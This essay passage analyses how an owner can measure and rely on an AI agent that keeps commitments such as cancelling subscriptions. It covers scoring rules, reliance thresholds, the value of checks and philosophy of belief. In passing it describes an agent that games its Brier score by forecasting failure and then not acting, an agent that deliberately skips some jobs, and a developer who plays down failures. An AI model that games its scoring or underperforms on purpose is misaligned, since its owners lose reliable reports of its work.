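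Suppose a friend reports that the same agent has kept 97 promises and broken three. The owner has checked 18 of the friend's earlier reports and found 16 right and two wrong, which gives an opinion about the friend of b₁ = 0.8, d₁ = 0.1 and u₁ = 0.1. If the friend's opinion about the agent is (b₂, d₂, u₂), the owner discounts it as follows:

$$b=b_1b_2,\qquad d=b_1d_2,\qquad u=d_1+u_1+b_1u_2$$

The discounted opinion has a belief of 0.761, a disbelief of 0.024 and an uncertainty, u, of 0.216. The owner converts it back into a record by multiplying the belief and the disbelief by 2/u, which gives about 7.1 kept promises and 0.2 broken ones. A report of 100 promises from a fairly reliable friend therefore counts as only about seven promises the owner saw personally, and it could never count as more than eight, however long the friend's record. If the owner has seen the agent keep ten promises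 out of ten, adding the discounted report raises the estimate from 0.917 to 0.937.

The formula converts disbelief in the source into uncertainty about the agent, so the owner ignores a known liar instead of believing the opposite. This is sensible if the liar's reports are unrelated to the truth. But if a merchant reliably praises agents that fail to cancel, the formula discards information the owner could use.

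The owner should also judge people by their reports, not their other dealings. A friend who always repays loans may still be careless about checking card statements. The same applies to an AI agent that vouches for another agent. Reports must also be independent, because two friends who repeat the same online review supply only one piece of evidence.

### Scoring an agent's own forecasts

An agent may be able to forecast its success on each job, and the owner can score these forecasts once the results are in. A common method is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast c and the result y, where y is 1 for a kept promise and 0 for a broken one:

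$$\text{Brier score}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, although *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* subtracts the score from 1 so that higher is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If the agent will succeed with probability p and forecasts c, its expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=p(1-p)+(c-p)^2$$

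which is smallest when c = p. Leaving out the squares would reward exaggeration. With a penalty of |c − y|, an agent with a 60% chance of success would do best to forecast 100%.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. An agent that forecasts a 0.97 chance of success on each of 100 jobs and succeeds on 97 scores 0.0291. Another agent forecasts 1 for 95 jobs, all of which succeed, and 0.4 for the other five, of which two succeed. Both agents are perfectly calibrated, but the second gets a better score, 0.012, because it gives lower forecasts for the doubtful jobs.

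For very reliable agents, the score barely penalizes overconfidence. An agent that succeeds 97% of the time and always forecasts 100% has an expected score of 0.0300, against 0.0291 for an honest forecast of 97%. The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence more heavily. It equals −ln c after a success and −ln(1 − c) after a failure, so it is infinite if the agent fails after forecasting 100%. For the same agent, a forecast of 99.9% has an expected logarithmic score of 0.208, against 0.135 for an honest one. Williams and colleagues used a rule of this kind in their main comparisons, and smoothed rates calculated from counts so that no prediction was exactly 0 or 1.

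The owner should record each forecast before the agent starts the job, or at least before anyone sees the result. Even then, a good score doesn't show that the agent is reliable. An agent that forecasts a 0% chance of success, doesn't cancel, and then fails gets a perfect Brier score. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest about events they can't control, but an agent can partly control whether it keeps its commitments. The owner therefore also needs to look at how often the agent keeps them.

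## When a probability is high enough to rely on

An owner who puts an agent's keeping rate at 0.97 still has to decide whether that is good enough, which depends on what is at stake. Suppose the owner could cancel a subscription by hand, and that leaving the job to the agent saves B dollars' worth of time if the agent keeps its promise. If the agent breaks the promise, the owner loses L dollars to an unwanted charge. Cancelling by hand counts as zero. The average gain from relying on the agent is then

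$$pB-(1-p)L$$

This is positive, and the owner should rely on the agent, when

$$p>\frac{L}{B+L}$$

With a gain of $10, the threshold rises quickly as the possible loss grows.

| Loss from a broken promise | Keeping rate needed | Average gain from relying on an agent with p = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.50 | $9.40 |
| $90 | 0.90 | $7.00 |
| $990 | 0.99 | −$20.00 |

The owner can rely on the agent when a failure would lose $90, but not when it would lose $990. The agent has a 0.97 probability of success, or odds of about 32 to 1, so the owner can rely on it as long as the loss from a failure is less than about 32 times the gain from a success.

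The sociologist James Coleman also argued that the decision to trust depends on expected gain and loss. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how people who recruit for network marketing exploit this. They tell stories that present the drawbacks of recruiting friends and family as benefits, so that joining looks rational when it didn't before. A developer who can't get an agent to keep its commitments more often could likewise make its failures sound minor.

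The threshold applies to one kind of promise at a time. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares this limited delegation with being willing to hand an agent any decision. Limited delegation needs only good results on average, and it can make sense even if the agent's values differ somewhat from the principal's. Unlimited delegation requires "total trust", which means that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, the principal must come to expect it to be at least t too.

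In one example, a principal who thinks rain is 50% likely must accept or refuse a bet on it, at odds not yet known. The agent will put the chance at either 60% or 40%, and the principal considers it so underconfident that 60% means certain rain and 40% means none. Whatever the odds, the principal expects to do at least as well by letting the agent decide as by deciding alone. But if a ticket that pays $1 for rain costs 90 cents and the agent's estimate is 60%, the agent will refuse it, while the principal would buy it after hearing that estimate. The principal can therefore have good reason to delegate a class of decisions without agreeing with every one.

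Herrmann and colleagues add that a capable agent may face different decisions than its owner would. An agent that can negotiate with merchants might discuss a two-year contract that its owner would never have considered. The owner should therefore base L on the jobs the agent will face, which may be riskier than the ones the owner used to do.

### What a check is worth

If the agent has a 0.97 probability of keeping a promise and each failure costs the owner $90, the owner loses an average of $2.70 per promise. Suppose the owner can find out for certain, the day before renewal, whether the agent has cancelled, and can cancel by hand if it hasn't. This check is worth making if it takes $1 worth of time. If each failure costs only $10, the average loss is $0.30 per promise, and the same check isn't worth making.

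At $990 the average loss is $29.70, but the check is not worth that much, because an owner who couldn't check would cancel by hand and lose nothing. The check is worth up to $9.70, the average amount the owner gains by being able to use the agent safely. The value of a perfect check is therefore the smaller of two amounts:

$$\min\{(1-p)L,\;pB\}$$

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that a check has value only if its result could change what someone does next. Reading a card statement after the renewal can't prevent that charge, though it may help with later decisions. The paper is about agents that act on stored information, such as a shipping address saved 60 days ago. An agent might reasonably use the address unchecked to send printed documents but confirm it before sending something valuable, although the address is equally likely to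 be right in both cases. Burgess's formula for the checking rate would miss this difference because it leaves out the size of the loss. In simulated tasks, the paper's method cut the average cost of checking by about a third compared with a fixed policy that had the same information, and both approved every safe action.

Most checks are imperfect. Suppose the $1 check gives the right answer nine times in ten, whether or not the agent has cancelled, and the owner cancels by hand whenever it reports a failure. The owner gains $10 when the agent has cancelled and the check confirms it, which happens 87.3% of the time. The owner loses L when the agent has failed and the check misses it, which happens 0.3% of the time. The average gain is

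$$0.873\times10-0.003L-1=7.73-0.003L$$

Without the check, it is 9.7 − 0.03L. Comparing the two gives three ranges.

| Loss from a broken promise | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about $73 | Rely on the agent without checking |
| About $73 to $2,577 | Check, and rely on the agent if the result is good |
| Above about $2,577 | Cancel by hand without checking |

Wang and colleagues prove that imperfect checks generally produce this sequence as the loss grows, although the middle range disappears if checking costs too much. Just above $2,577, the owner would still rely on the agent after a good result, but the check would gain the owner less, on average, than the $1 it costs. Above $2,910, even a good result leaves too much risk, so an owner who paid for a check would still cancel by hand.

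Small differences near these boundaries can have large effects. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much work to delegate to an AI system and how carefully to check it. For any given level of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share delegated, so the best choice is almost always to delegate everything or nothing. A worker who becomes slightly better at spotting errors may therefore switch from doing all the work by hand to delegating all of it.

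The employee's choice can also harm the company. Suppose a check costs $3 and an agent with a keeping rate of 0.97 saves the employee and the company $10 each when it succeeds. If a failure costs the employee $90, the employee does better not to check, because checking would prevent an average loss of only $2.70. If the same failure costs the company $990, the company loses a net average of $20 on every unchecked job. The employee isn't being careless or overestimating the agent, so better information about its keeping rate wouldn't solve the problem. The company would have to make checking cheaper or give the employee more reason to check.

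### Many promises at once

If each promise is worth relying on separately, a hundred of them usually are too, because average gains and losses add up. Suppose an agent keeps each of 100 promises independently with probability 0.99. With a gain of $10 and a loss of $90, the owner gains an average of $900 in total and should expect about one failure. The chance of no failures is much lower than 0.99:

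$$0.99^{100}\approx0.37$$

The chance of complete success matters most when one failure would spoil the whole job. Suppose a company asks an agent to move 100 regular payments to a new bank account before it closes the old one. If a single missed payment would ruin the operation, and the company needs a 0.9 chance of complete success, the agent must have about a 0.999 chance of moving each payment. Failures can also do more harm as they accumulate. If an agent has a 0.99 chance of preventing each of 100 unwanted charges, an owner who can absorb two charges but would miss the rent after a third has about an 8% chance of missing it.

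If an agent has a 99% chance of keeping each of 100 promises, but the outcomes aren't independent, its chance of keeping them all could be anything from 0 to 99%. It is 99% if the promises can only fail together, because of a single fault. It is 0 if the agent always breaks exactly one promise, picked at random.

### Whether a high probability justifies belief

People who say they trust an agent to cancel often believe that it will cancel, not just that the odds favour relying on it. The simplest link between probability and belief is the Lockean thesis, which Richard Foley named after a suggestion by John Locke. As Silva explains in *The Lockean Thesis*, it holds that believing something is rational exactly when a sufficiently high degree of confidence in it is rational. Philosophers place this threshold somewhere between 0.5 and 1 but disagree about where. If it is 0.95 and an agent has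 a 99% chance of keeping a particular promise, its owner can rationally believe that it will keep that promise.

The agent that always breaks exactly one promise in a hundred is a problem for this thesis. For each of 100 promises, its owner can rationally believe that the agent will keep it. If combining rational beliefs always produces a rational belief, the owner can also rationally believe that the agent will keep all 100. Yet the owner knows that it will break one. This is the lottery paradox, which philosophers usually present with a lottery that has one winning ticket. Each ticket will very probably lose, but it would be absurd to conclude that they all will.

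The agent might keep all 100 independent promises, so the owner doesn't contradict anything they know by believing that it will keep each one. But if they combine those beliefs, they will believe that the agent will keep all 100, which has only a 37% chance of being true. With 300 such promises, the chance of at least one failure exceeds 95%, so the owner could believe of every promise that the agent will keep it, and also believe that it will break at least one. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after an author who checks every statement in a book and then admits in the preface that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

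A common solution is to deny that combining rational beliefs always produces another rational belief. This suits the owner fairly well, since they can believe that the agent will keep each promise while setting some money aside for failures. Another solution is to require certainty for belief, but then the owner could believe almost nothing about what the agent will do.

The threshold could also depend on the stakes. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, discuss a case that motivates this idea. Hannah has told Sarah that a sandwich contains almond butter, and Sarah happily gives it to a friend with no allergies. When her visitor is a nephew with a severe peanut allergy, she gives him tuna instead, because she can't tell almond butter from peanut butter by looking. Her evidence is the same in both cases. If the threshold for belief rose with the stakes,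 an owner with a 0.97 agent could believe that it will cancel when $90 is at stake but not when $990 is. Ross and Schroeder find it more plausible that high stakes change how people use a belief than whether they have it.

### Acting on probabilities alone

An owner might avoid these puzzles by having no outright belief about whether the agent will keep its promise. The probability and the possible gains and losses are enough to decide whether to rely on the agent and whether to check. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that the Lockean thesis allows people to throw away good information, as Wheeler (2014) recounts in *Character Matching and the Locke Pocket of Belief*. An owner who rounds both 0.96 and 0.999 up to "it will cancel" loses the information that only the second agent is reliable enough when $990 is at stake.

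The cost of rounding 0.97 up to certainty depends on the stakes. If a broken promise would lose the owner $10, rounding up does no harm, because the owner wouldn't pay $1 for a check anyway. At $90, an owner who treats the cancellation as certain skips a perfect check and is $1.70 worse off on average. At $990, the same owner loses an average of $20 per promise, while checking would have gained $8.70.

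Still, nobody can reason with probabilities about everything. Ross and Schroeder imagine Renzo, who has 20 minutes to return a DVD. One train costs $3 and will get him there on time. The other costs $2 but may not stop near the store, in which case he will have to pay a $5 fine. Renzo compares these outcomes without considering that the fares may have changed or that someone might mug him on the way. If he considered every possibility, he would run out of time before he chose a train. He also can't calculate which possibilities are safe to ignore, because he would have to consider them all to do so. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, accepted that people must treat some uncertain consequences as sure.

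Even the reliance threshold requires treating some uncertain outcomes as settled. An owner who sets L at $90 assumes that the merchant will charge that amount and won't refund it. An owner waiting on 20 promises faces more than a million combinations of kept and broken ones, too many to budget for separately. It is more practical for the owner to plan as if the agent will keep them all, while holding some money in reserve.

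Planning in this way may not require belief, however. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, distinguishes belief from acceptance, which can reasonably vary with the practical pressures of a situation. When drawing up a budget, an owner could accept that the agent will cancel, but not when deciding whether to leave a $990 contract in its hands. Ross and Schroeder, who stay closer to ordinary talk of belief, think that people are disposed by default to treat some uncertain things as true in their reasoning, but stop when a mistake would obviously have serious consequences. On both accounts, the owner can treat a promise as settled for some purposes and go back to the probability for others. The unquestioning attitude Nguyen describes would make it harder to go back.

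### Whether a record can support trust in one promise

An owner's only evidence about whether an agent will keep its 101st promise may be its record on the first hundred. Some philosophers doubt that such statistics can justify a belief about a single case, however high the probability.

*Belief, Credence, and Norms* (Buchak, 2014) compares two accidents. In the first, a blue bus hits a car, and the only evidence of who owned it is that one company runs 80% of the city's blue buses. Most courts would not hold that company liable. In the second, two companies run equal numbers of green buses, and an eyewitness who is right 75% of the time says the bus belonged to one of them. A court could plausibly find against that company, although the probability is lower. Buchak thinks rational belief follows the same pattern.

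Someone can even stop believing a claim when she becomes more confident in it. In another of Buchak's examples, Kelly is 95% sure that she won't win a prize, because she thinks that another contestant who hates her will choose the winner. She then learns that a fair lottery with 100 tickets will decide the winner. Her confidence that she will lose rises to 99%, but she no longer believes outright that she will lose, only that she almost certainly will.

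Buchak suggests that the difference may lie in how the evidence connects to the fact. The witness's report depends on which bus was there, while the companies' market shares would be the same whichever bus hit the car. Similarly, the agent's record of 97 kept promises is the same whether or not it keeps the next one. But a log entry showing that the agent has submitted the form probably wouldn't exist if the agent had done nothing. Even if such entries are right only 95% of the time, one of them might justify believing that the agent has acted on this occasion, when its record could not.

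Buchak agrees that people should bet according to the probabilities, and relying on the agent is a kind of bet, so none of this changes the reliance threshold. But she argues that blame requires belief. Someone who is 99% sure that a person stole a candy bar, and believes it, feels mildly indignant. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a person robbed a hungry orphan doesn't feel a fifth of the indignation that the crime deserves. Suppose that nine in ten of an agent's failures happen because it drops the job and the rest because a website crashes. When an unwanted charge appears, there is a 90% chance that the agent dropped the job. On Buchak's view, that figure alone doesn't entitle the owner to blame anyone for this failure, and the owner should look at the log first. Enoch and Spectre call the difficulty of explaining such cases the problem of statistical resentment.

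The law review article *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues the opposite, that statistical evidence should be enough on its own even for a criminal conviction. One reason to doubt Buchak's distinction is that an eyewitness's 75% reliability is also a statistic, and so is the reliability of a log entry. Buchak replies that whether someone deserves blame on given evidence can't depend on how we describe that evidence, so one description must be right. This reply assumes that our ordinary practice of blaming people is sound, which a defender of statistical evidence could dispute.

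An agent's own record may also be better evidence than the share of buses a company owns. Silva (2023), in *Merely statistical evidence*, accepts that statistics don't justify believing that a ticket in an ordinary lottery will lose, but argues that they can justify beliefs in some other cases. For example, a man who can't remember locking his car can rationally believe that he did, because he knows that he habitually locks it and rarely forgets. Silva also describes a lottery machine that is supposed to reject odd-numbered tickets but very occasionally misreads one. Someone with an odd-numbered ticket can rationally believe it will lose, although they couldn't in a fair lottery with the same chance of losing. Silva's explanation is that the machine is disposed to achieve a goal, and the statistics reflect how well it does so.

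By this reasoning, an owner could believe that an agent will keep promise 101 if its record reflects a disposition to cancel that occasionally fails. The case seems weaker for an agent that deliberately skips 3% of its jobs at random. It also keeps 97% of its promises, but whether it cancels a particular subscription is much like a lottery. Because both agents have the same rate, the owner would need to know what causes the failures.

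In *The presumption of assurance*, Faulkner (2021) questions whether someone who consults a record is trusting at all. He imagines telling a friend that he won't drink at the bar tonight. The friend could treat this as evidence, like a thermometer reading, and weigh it against the many evenings when he said the same thing and then drank. Or the friend could take him at his word, presuming that the assurance is genuine and setting aside the chance that it is empty. On this view, a record of kept promises can support a forecast, but trust involves a presumption that goes beyond the record.

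An owner who takes the word of an agent with a known failure rate of 3% will sometimes believe something false. With $10 at stake, this doesn't change what the owner does, because a 3% chance of failure is too low to justify a check anyway. With $90 at stake, a check is worth making, and an owner who takes the agent's word will skip it.
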